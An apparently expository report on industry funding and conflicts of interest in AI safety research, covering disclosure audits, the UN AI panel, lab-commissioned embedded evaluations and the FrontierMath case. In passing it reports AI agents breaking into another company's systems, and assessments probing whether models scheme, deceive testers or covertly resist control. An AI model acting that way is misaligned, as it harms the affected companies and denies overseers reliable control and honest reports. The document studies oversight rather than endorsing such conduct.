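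In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) counted funding directly at ten leading AI conferences, using a database that extracts funders' names from papers' acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%, and the remaining 39% named no funder. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. These company shares are far below those based on researchers' employers, partly because company researchers seldom name their employer as a funder.

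Gnewuch and Ruas also found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. They did not separate safety papers from the rest, so their study cannot show whether funded authors choose different safety topics, but it does show that an analyst can collect funding data for tens of thousands of papers.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* applied a similar method to safety papers. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder appeared in 10. Authors choose what to acknowledge, so a paper that omits a grant looks the same as one that had none.

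## Checking conflict-of-interest disclosures

An auditor can tell these two kinds of paper apart by comparing each paper's conflict-of-interest disclosure, which many journals call a competing-interests statement, with other records of its authors' funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) adopts a definition under which people have a conflict of interest when some influence or loyalty tends to make their judgement less reliable than usual, whether or not they give in to it. An author who declares a tie is therefore not admitting to bias.

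### What authors should declare

A useful disclosure names the company, the kind of tie, the dates and the company's influence over the study, such as approving the design or seeing the results first. Amounts help because a $500,000 grant is a much larger tie than a paid hotel bill. In AI research, authors should also declare computing credits, early access to models and access to private data.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) wrote a good disclosure for their own paper, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They listed a paid talk at Amazon, conference accommodation that Google and Meta covered, and a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 that named one of them but paid him nothing. They also declared that Microsoft had given money and cloud credits to a research centre that two of them belong to. They suggest that independent authors replace the usual "no competing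 interests" with a sentence that specifically rules out funding, collaboration and employment. This leaves authors less room to decide privately that a grant doesn't count.

Journals also set a time window for disclosures. *Nature* asks about the previous three years, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about four, and *Science* about five. If a researcher's Meta grant ended in January 2022 and the paper came out in June 2026, only *Science* would expect a declaration. Medical journals have a standard form, but DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025) point out in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* that each journal applies its own policy and can seldom check the answers.

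Machine learning conferences were late to adopt conflict-of-interest disclosures. For *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers published between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and a computer vision conference. Only three contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Yet 15% to 20% of the papers by authors with only university affiliations mentioned a company in their acknowledgements, where a careful reader could have spotted the tie.

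NeurIPS began requiring authors to declare funding and competing interests in 2020. As of February 2025, according to Bosten and Kleinberg, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, still did not require such a declaration. Conferences collect lists of authors' employers and recent collaborators to avoid assigning papers to friendly reviewers, but readers never see these lists. Many AI safety papers appear only on labs' websites or online forums, where no disclosure rule applies.

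### How to audit a paper

The auditor first lists the authors and identifies each one by employer and publication record, since many people share a name. The auditor then searches for each author in research funding databases, the acknowledgements of their other papers, their CVs, and company announcements of grants and fellowships. For AI safety, the auditor would also check the award lists of the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Each tie needs a date and, if possible, a second source.

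The auditor then drops any ties outside the journal's time window and compares the rest with those disclosed in the paper. Suppose four researchers publish a paper on age limits for chatbots in June 2026 and declare no competing interests. The journal's window is three years.

| Author | Tie | Where the auditor found it | Date | Within three years? | Mentioned in the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
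| Chen | OpenAI credits | The paper's acknowledgements | 2025 | Yes | Yes, but not as a competing interest |
| Diaz | Google research award | Google's award page | 2024 | Yes | No |
| Evans | Internship at Meta | CV | Late 2021 | No | No |
| Farah | Grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares | Foundation's tax return | 2025 | Yes, but the rule may not cover it | No |

Diaz's award is the clearest omission. Chen told readers about the credits but left them out of the formal statement. Evans had nothing to declare, although *Science* would have expected the internship to be disclosed. Farah's grant is lab-derived philanthropy, which the auditor should record separately because many journals' rules don't mention it. The auditor should write to the authors before publishing any of this. Diaz, for example, may have declined the award, or it may have gone to someone else with the same name.

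A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of independence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues tested their own search by comparing public funding data with the CVs of academics who edit journals. Public data revealed only 14% of the years in which a given company had funded an editor. If each funded year had an independent 14% chance of leaving a public trace, the chance of finding at least one trace in $k$ years would be

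$$1 - (1 - 0.14)^k$$

This is 36% for three years of funding and 53% for five. Traces from different years are not independent, since a company that announces one year of a grant has probably announced the others. But the figure shows how much an auditor misses by skipping the CVs.

### Half of the papers in one field

The closest test so far of the whole claim, from hidden ties to research topics, comes from social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and checked their 1,210 authors for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. An author had a tie if they had worked for one of these companies, received its funding or collaborated with its employees within the journal's disclosure window. The team checked every funding and employment tie by hand against a second source.

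| What they measured | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% | 5–12% |
| Papers declaring a competing interest | 13% | 10–17% |
| Papers mentioning a company tie anywhere | 20% | 15–25% |
| Papers with a disclosable tie | 49% | 43–55% |
| Papers declaring no competing interests that had a tie | 42% | 36–49% |
| Authors with a tie | 21% | 19–23% |
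| Academic editors with a tie | 34% | 23–43% |
| Named peer reviewers with a tie | 30% | 20–40% |

About three in five of the papers with ties to AI companies disclosed none of them. Disclosure did not clearly improve over time. Authors were about as likely to leave out one kind of tie as another, so the omissions don't seem to come from a shared belief that only certain ties, such as employment, need to be disclosed.

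Only a fifth of the authors had ties, but a paper counts as tied if any of its authors has one. The top tenth of authors had 79% of the total years of company support, with each company's years counted separately, and one author had 33 such years. Authors with three or more papers in the sample were likely to have a tie, and nearly everyone with six or more had one. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeking out scientists who were already famous.

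Editors and peer reviewers help decide which papers are published. The team identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers. Editors with recent company ties had handled 35% of those papers, and none of the published papers mentioned these ties. Editors with ties also handled work by their own recent co-authors in 11% of cases. The team found no such cases among editors without ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that 80% of the papers had a tie among the authors, editors or reviewers. Reviewers are usually anonymous, so the estimate assumes that the anonymous ones resembled the 82 who had agreed to be named, which is hard to check. The figure also counts a paper about X as tied if one reviewer had a Google grant.

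The 49% figure also depends on a broad definition of a tie. Collaboration, the most common kind, includes having written an unrelated paper with a Microsoft researcher three years earlier. Many academics wouldn't regard that as a competing interest, so a future audit should report money and employment separately. But public data rarely include consulting, shares, board seats or unrestricted gifts, and the CV check shows that they miss most funding too. The team did not release its list of ties because it could not anonymize it, so nobody else can recheck individual cases.

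### Ties and topics

To look for agenda bias, Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped the papers by how many sources they cited in common. The five resulting clusters covered different topics: misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. If ties were unrelated to topic, about 49% of the papers in each cluster would be expected to have one. Three clusters fitted that expectation. Ties were more common than expected in the misinformation sharing cluster, where many papers described experiments on people who share false headlines. They were less common than expected in the platform dynamics cluster, which covers features that affect everyone on a platform, such as its network structure.

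The cluster on misinformation sharing had nearly twice as many papers as the one on platform dynamics, although its papers received half as many citations each. Across the sample, papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the rest, counting citations, news stories, policy documents and social media posts. Company support may therefore have made research on users more visible than scientific interest alone would have. But papers with ties may also have attracted attention because their authors had better data or were already well known.

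The clusters are small, with 31 to 82 papers each. If the true rate of ties were 49% in every cluster, chance alone could easily produce an observed rate from 31% to 67% in the smallest cluster and from 38% to 60% in the largest. Papers that share authors are not independent, which widens these ranges further, so only a large difference between two clusters would be convincing.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot separate industrial selection from a change in what individual researchers chose to study. The companies' habit of sharing more data on users than on algorithms may also have mattered.

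These figures don't apply directly to AI safety, even though three of the four companies also develop AI models. The papers appeared in general science journals with written disclosure rules, whereas most technical safety research appears at conferences. Researchers also have freer access to AI models, and much of the money for AI safety comes from philanthropies, which the social media study did not count as companies.

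The study's topics don't match the levels of safety measures either. Discouraging people from sharing false headlines is a user-level measure. Research on platform dynamics concerns the product, so its nearest equivalent in AI is research on the model itself, which labs fund generously. The study therefore supports the prediction that company ties favour research on users over research on the product. It doesn't estimate how ties affect research on liability, licensing or other structural measures.

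### One in three language-processing papers

Bosten and Kleinberg studied a field much closer to AI safety, at a far larger scale. They downloaded nearly every paper published by the ACL's conferences, workshops and journals between 2000 and 2024, and kept 58,687 after removing those with missing or garbled affiliations. They searched the affiliations for company names such as OpenAI and for abbreviations such as "Ltd". They counted a paper as having a conflict of interest if at least one author listed a company.

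By that definition, 27.65% of the papers had a conflict. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was highest at the most prestigious conferences, with 35% at EMNLP and 32% at the ACL's main conference over the whole period, compared with 18% at workshops.

The authors printed their affiliations on the first page, so none of these conflicts was secret. The "one in three" figure counts these stated affiliations and shouldn't be compared with the undisclosed ties in social media research. It includes papers written entirely by company staff, which made up 2.7% of the total, and leaves out a professor whose whole group is funded by a Google grant. In the social media papers, counting funding and collaboration as well as employment raised the share with ties from 8% to 49%. The increase would have to be smaller in language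 processing, where company authors are already common, but finding out how much smaller would require an audit.

### Why people and papers can't be divided

In a 2025 paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the number of people Meta said it had funded with the number of papers that disclosed its funding. Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 people who had received its grants or fellowships through open competitions, but OpenAlex listed only 472 papers in which independent academics acknowledged money from Facebook or Meta.

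Dividing 472 by 1,000 doesn't give the share of funded researchers who disclosed their funding, because 472 is a number of papers and 1,000 is a number of people. If each of the 1,000 people wrote five papers alone with Meta's money, 5,000 papers should have acknowledged Meta, and the disclosure rate would be 9%. If they instead worked in 250 teams of four and each team wrote two papers, there would be only 500 papers, and the rate would be 94%.

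The two lists also cover different things, so comparing them doesn't show how often papers acknowledge Meta's funding. Some of the 472 papers may acknowledge private grants that Meta never announced, some fellows may have published nothing yet, and OpenAlex misses some acknowledgements. The comparison is still a good reason to make a proper estimate, which would mean finding the papers that the money supported for each person on Meta's list and counting how many acknowledged it.

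Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found authors who acknowledged company funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. They doubt that such authors mean to deceive anyone, and suspect that researchers consider their ties irrelevant to their choices. Studies of doctors suggest that people are poor judges of whether such ties influence them. Hagendorff and Meding cite evidence that small gifts influence even doctors who believe they are unaffected.

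### Ties in policy advice

Policymakers also read articles and reports that are not published in journals. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article calling on policymakers to require strong evidence before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. They found that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs.

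The article had already addressed the issue in a note added in October 2024, four months before the critique appeared. The note stated that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" besides their universities, and that the piece gave only their personal views. Casper and colleagues consider the note inadequate because it does not name those authors or the companies.

Casper and colleagues are right to criticize the missing disclosures, since readers can't weigh a tie they don't know about. But calling the ties "conveniently hidden" goes further than their evidence. Anyone could have found these affiliations in a quick search, and most of the authors had no such tie. The article also supported incident reporting and the monitoring of AI systems, which labs might find burdensome. Casper and colleagues were themselves arguing the other side of the policy debate, for regulation that would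 produce more evidence. These facts don't excuse the omission, but they make it hard to infer that the companies' interests shaped the article.

The second case is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members took office in February 2026. Some members work openly for AI companies. AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026) lists a senior director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft among them. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

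The public could not read those disclosures when the panel published its first report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, published in July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and had published no declarations by individual members. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, traces part of the problem to the panel's founding document, which did not set out how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure.

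Other scientific bodies handle members' declarations in different ways. The table draws on Tucker and colleagues' comparison and, for the European Union, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

| Body | What happens to members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search them in a public database |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Each expert makes a public declaration |
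| World Health Organization | The organisation discloses members' interests before meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A standing committee reviews them in confidence |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members must declare interests; the panel had published none by July 2026 |

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. One can acknowledge a conflict without accepting that it changed any of the panel's conclusions.

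A standard audit of company funding would miss a researcher's indirect ties to a lab through its donors. These ties also vary in strength. An investor who owns shares in a lab gains when its sales grow, whereas someone who gave money to OpenAI when it was purely a nonprofit may have no financial stake. An auditor should record who financed whom, when, and whether the funder still stands to gain.

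The panel has also faced a complaint about its agenda. Its first thematic brief covered an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the brief treated the incident mainly as a failure of the model and put technical fixes ahead of corporate liability. The brief did describe liability as an established way to make those responsible bear the costs, but raised doubts about how to apply it to advanced AI.

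If the complaint is fair, the brief favoured model-level measures over a structural one, as the claim about company funding would predict. But the members' expertise could explain this equally well, since a computer scientist with no ties to any lab might also have looked first for a technical explanation. Tucker and colleagues had noted in July that the panel's priorities resembled the research interests of its most prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity.

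### A tool to borrow from cancer research

Auditing thousands of papers by hand would take years. In cancer research, DeBono and colleagues tested InfluenceMapper, a tool that uses a language model to read the funding statements, acknowledgements and declarations at the end of a paper. The model is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini trained on 7,861 biomedical papers that people had labelled. For each organisation it finds, the tool picks from 12 possible relationships with the study, such as funding it or supplying data, and 28 with individual authors, such as employing them.

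The team ran the tool on 2,046 studies of whether benzene, cobalt and the sweetener aspartame cause cancer. People then identified which organisations belonged to industry or took its money, because names such as "Benzene Health Research Consortium" confused the model. Two researchers checked every industry tie that the tool had reported. They calculated its positive predictive value, the proportion of reported ties that were real:

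$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{true ties reported}}{\text{true ties reported} + \text{false ties reported}}$$

| Reported tie | Benzene | Cobalt | Aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company funded the study | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Author received a research grant from a company | 83% | 59% | 54% |

The tool was nearly perfect at recognising company-funded studies but often wrong about which authors had received grants. For aspartame, it reported about 102 such grants, of which 55 were real. A person would have to check each reported grant before anyone published an author's name. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

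The tool can miss many ties despite its high positive predictive value. If a set of papers contained 100 ties and the tool reported only ten, all of them correct, that value would be 100%. DeBono and colleagues did not measure how many ties the tool missed. They found 52 studies in which an author worked for a company or an industry-funded body but disclosed no ties. The software that extracts the text also failed to find an affiliation for about half of the authors.

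To use the tool for AI safety, researchers could retrain it on conference papers and add categories for computing credits and early model access. They should also label a random sample of papers by hand, including papers in which the tool found no ties, to estimate how many it misses. The tool reads only what authors have printed, so it would speed up the comparison with the printed paper but not the search through CVs and award pages.

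### What a disclosure leaves out

Even a complete disclosure shows only that a tie exists. Suppose two researchers declare identical OpenAI grants for work on model training. One had already studied model training for ten years, while the other dropped a project on liability to qualify for the grant. Their disclosures would read the same, although the grant changed only the second researcher's topic.

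Disclosure can also backfire. Hagendorff and Meding describe research by Cain and colleagues, who found that people told about an adviser's conflict of interest do not discount the advice enough, and sometimes trust the adviser more for being open. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may also feel free to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. Hagendorff and Meding still want conferences to require disclosure, because without it readers can't take conflicts into account at all.

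Disclosures also cannot show whether funding has skewed which safety measures get studied. If AI companies paid for 100 studies of break reminders and none of age limits, every author could declare the funding in full, and the disclosures still would not show that the companies had funded no research on age limits.

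## Examining who evaluates safety measures and on what terms

An evaluator with no financial ties to disclose can still depend on a lab. Only the lab can give outsiders access to a model it hasn't released, and in return it can demand the right to remove material from their report. Anyone judging an evaluation's independence therefore has to check its terms as well as the evaluators' finances.

These terms became a public issue in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of several labs called for embedded assessments, in which outside assessors work inside a lab with privileged access. Earlier outside evaluators often had limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even the best assessments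 lacked features standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

### Five questions about independence

1. Who pays? A lab that pays an evaluator can decline to renew the contract, and payment that depends on the findings is worse. Free computing and model credits count too, because an evaluator may come to rely on them.
2. Who chooses the question? An evaluator can have complete freedom to answer a question that the lab picked.
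3. Who grants access? It is nearly always the lab, so what matters is whether the lab can refuse a request without the public finding out.
4. Who may delay or edit the report? A short delay to fix a security hole protects users, but a veto lets the lab bury bad news.
5. Where did the staff come from, and where may they go next? Someone who hopes for a job at the lab has a reason to be gentle, and a former employee may still hold its shares.

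In September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, set out its own minimum terms in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Stephen Casper, whose criticism of undisclosed ties in policy advice was discussed earlier. Many of the other signatories lead organisations that could be hired for this work. Their interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, and several would cost evaluators business.

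The table compares the letter with two assessments. The first is a six-week pilot at OpenAI by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce published the pilot's terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The second is a study at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do.

| Question | Forum's minimum | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
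| Who pays? | No reward that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with the lab | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free model access |
| What is the subject? | Several evaluators should cover a range of risks | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
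| Who grants access? | The lab, at the level of its highly privileged employees | OpenAI, which decides on each further request | Anthropic, which promised "employee-like access" |
| Who may edit the report? | The lab may make time-limited redactions for reasons such as security and privacy | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Anthropic may redact any non-public information |
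| What about staff? | Evaluators disclose and mitigate conflicts | OpenAI approves each person and can screen for conflicts | One assessor was discussing a job with Anthropic |

Transluce's payment terms are good, but its access is poor, and it describes that access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It has promised to report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. A bigger gap is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It will study at least one such model, and the public will learn nothing about that model from the report. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

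### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four areas for assessors to cover and seven principles for them to follow. One of the principles gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors.

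Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the people who control them. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on this subject, including on a joint test of training designed to prevent scheming. Under the rules that Bak-Coleman and colleagues used to audit social media research, those joint projects would count as a tie to OpenAI. They also gave Apollo's staff experience that few other outsiders have.

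Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of the other assessments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI and METR agree on which run METR will examine and what access it will have, and METR sets its own priorities within those terms. Goodfire will study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of them.

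Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is unusual for a lab to have recently tried to buy its assessor. Goodfire may supply useful safety research without being an independent judge of OpenAI.

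Under the publication terms that Mowshowitz quotes for Apollo, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo couldn't report it unless the logs showed it or OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo could still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it couldn't tell readers what the engineer had said.

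OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets protocols for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and responsible disclosure periods. A cooling-off period is a minimum gap between working for the assessor and working for the company, in either order. It makes a job offer less valuable by delaying the start date. A responsible disclosure period delays publication while the company fixes what the assessor found. This delay makes sense for a flaw attackers could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that a training method doesn't work.

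Critics focused on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees worried about their jobs would probably say less under that rule. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

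### What Anthropic removed

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR's staff changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic had narrower rights to redact the next assessment, but it removed much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. It probably removed more because the second assessment drew on far more confidential material than the first review, which METR based on a single internal report.

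METR was free to share its main conclusions and to describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but publicly disagreed with the company by saying it was plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would have had little reason to publish that. But readers can't check METR's reasoning without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

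One of the other evaluators Anthropic chose is also its business partner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services built on Anthropic's models. The partnership may bring in a tiny part of Accenture's revenue, so Accenture could meet Anthropic's condition but fail the forum's rule against other significant business with the lab.

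### Philanthropy between the lab and the evaluator

METR states on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier labs or at their direction. It does use "significant free tokens" from labs, which let it run their models without charge. A lab could withdraw these tokens after a harsh report. METR could presumably use other money to buy access to released models, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones.

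OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Stan reported that Redwood runs on the $36 million grant described earlier, from the charity Coefficient Giving, so OpenAI could not have punished an unwelcome finding by cutting Redwood's budget. OpenAI still controlled what the investigators saw. It later fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the two groups. NPR's account doesn't show that his firing was connected to the investigation, but outside evaluators lose help when their contact inside a company leaves.

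Joseph Bak-Coleman, the biologist who led the audit of social media research, doubts that passing funding through a charity makes evaluators independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he mapped the ties among AI companies, charities linked to the effective altruism movement, and the forum's 12 member organisations. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, a forum member, previously worked for OpenAI, a university centre, and a philanthropy that funds AI safety.

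Bak-Coleman borrows his test from METR's own conflict policy, which asks whether a "reasonable person" outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading a full account of the staff's conflicts. He asks readers to imagine that the AI companies were BP and Shell. His argument is about the structure and whether the public will trust it, not about any individual's motives. He gives no example of an assessment whose findings changed because of a donor.

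There is a good case that funding an evaluator through a charity reduces a lab's control over it. Suppose a critical report wipes $1 billion off a lab's value. A donor who owns 0.5% of the lab loses only $5 million. To prevent that loss, the donor would have to pressure the charity's staff to pressure the evaluator, and any of these people could refuse or tell a journalist. METR also lists more than a dozen sources of support, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, so it could probably survive the loss of any one of them. By contrast, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, the tobacco case Bak-Coleman cites, depended on a single cigarette company.

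This separation reduces outcome bias more than agenda bias. A donor who believes that model testing is the best protection from AI will fund people who test models, and doesn't need to comment on any result. If the donor's wealth comes from a lab, that is industrial selection, and no rule about editorial control would prevent it. METR's ban on donations from lab employees doesn't cover investors. Its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. However, Tallinn's support for liability laws shows that an investor's priorities need not match the company's.

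On its website, METR calls independent funding "crucial" to its freedom to choose the research it finds most promising. Some people involved in the forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that the forum published in December 2025. Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum. Transluce therefore helped write the standard it will use to document its independence at OpenAI.

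### Gaps in the forum's standard

Bak-Coleman (2026) examined AEF-1 in December in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluation staff simultaneously work for the lab or its direct competitors. Someone who left the lab last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He contrasts this question with journals' disclosure rules, which include time windows.

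He gives three examples. One assessor on METR's November study of Anthropic was in talks about a job there, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Another researcher had advised OpenAI on persuasion risks, and OpenAI lists them as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. That researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. A third left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist didn't mention his previous job.

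In the first case, METR itself published the information about the job talks that Bak-Coleman cites, even though the checklist question didn't require it. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, and a careful evaluator would take that to include a job offer. But the checklist should not depend on evaluators reading it that carefully, and the forum could close this gap by adding a time window.

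AEF-1 forbids the lab under evaluation to control the evaluator, but doesn't explicitly forbid a rival lab to do so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar the arrangement. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Bak-Coleman points to a stricter rule from American heart specialists, whose guideline panel members can discuss a product if they have ties to its competitor but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

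An evaluator with ties to a developer's rival would gain from being too harsh, which is the opposite of the usual worry about bias. This could apply to philanthropy as well. Coefficient's main donors put money into Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, before Coefficient's grant supported Redwood.

### The FrontierMath benchmark

All five questions depend on readers knowing who paid, and in one prominent case they did not. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of original mathematics problems so hard that leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

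Epoch had not disclosed the funding to the paper's readers or, more seriously, to many of the mathematicians. A contractor for Epoch complained about this on LessWrong in January 2025. TechCrunch reported that six significant contributors had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

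Epoch explained the terms in *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025). OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions. It had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Epoch then set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, which gave Epoch a way to detect a model that had learned the answers.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But a contract that hid the sponsor gave people a reason to suspect a result that may have been honest. The contributors had also lost the chance to decide whether to work for OpenAI.

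### What the assessments can find

Better terms would not change the subject of an assessment. OpenAI's four are all model-level.

| Assessor | What it examines | Level | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Model | Change the training or the monitoring |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Model | Debug the training run |
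| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run, with a test of monitors to follow | Model | Retrain the model or improve the monitors |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Model | Write better tests |

OpenAI's earlier outside testing had a similar focus. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists assessments of GPT-5 for deception, hacking, help with laboratory work, and the ability to act alone for long periods. The outside teams used their own methods, which gave some protection from outcome bias, but every assessment concerned something the model might do.

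None of these assessments can establish whether a release limit is warranted. Suppose Apollo finds that a model deceives its testers in 3% of trials. Whether OpenAI should hold the model back for three months also depends on how many people would use it, what harm they would suffer, what rivals would release in the meantime, and how much OpenAI could fix. These questions are outside Apollo's scope. The assessments are even less able to evaluate liability, which would require evidence from courts, insurers and injured users.

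An assessment can still influence a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch, and the committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report. But Transluce's published terms don't oblige the committee to act on it. Under the coding rules set out earlier, an audit gets a second, structural code only if a bad result can block a release, so the pilot is coded only at the model level. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded assessments may achieve little if labs give the findings little weight in their decisions.

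METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to assessing a structural measure. Anthropic set the early warning threshold for itself, and METR gave an opinion on whether the company had applied it correctly. If crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to delay or restrict a model, METR was checking compliance with a voluntary structural measure. It did not test whether the threshold is in the right place or whether a binding law would work better.

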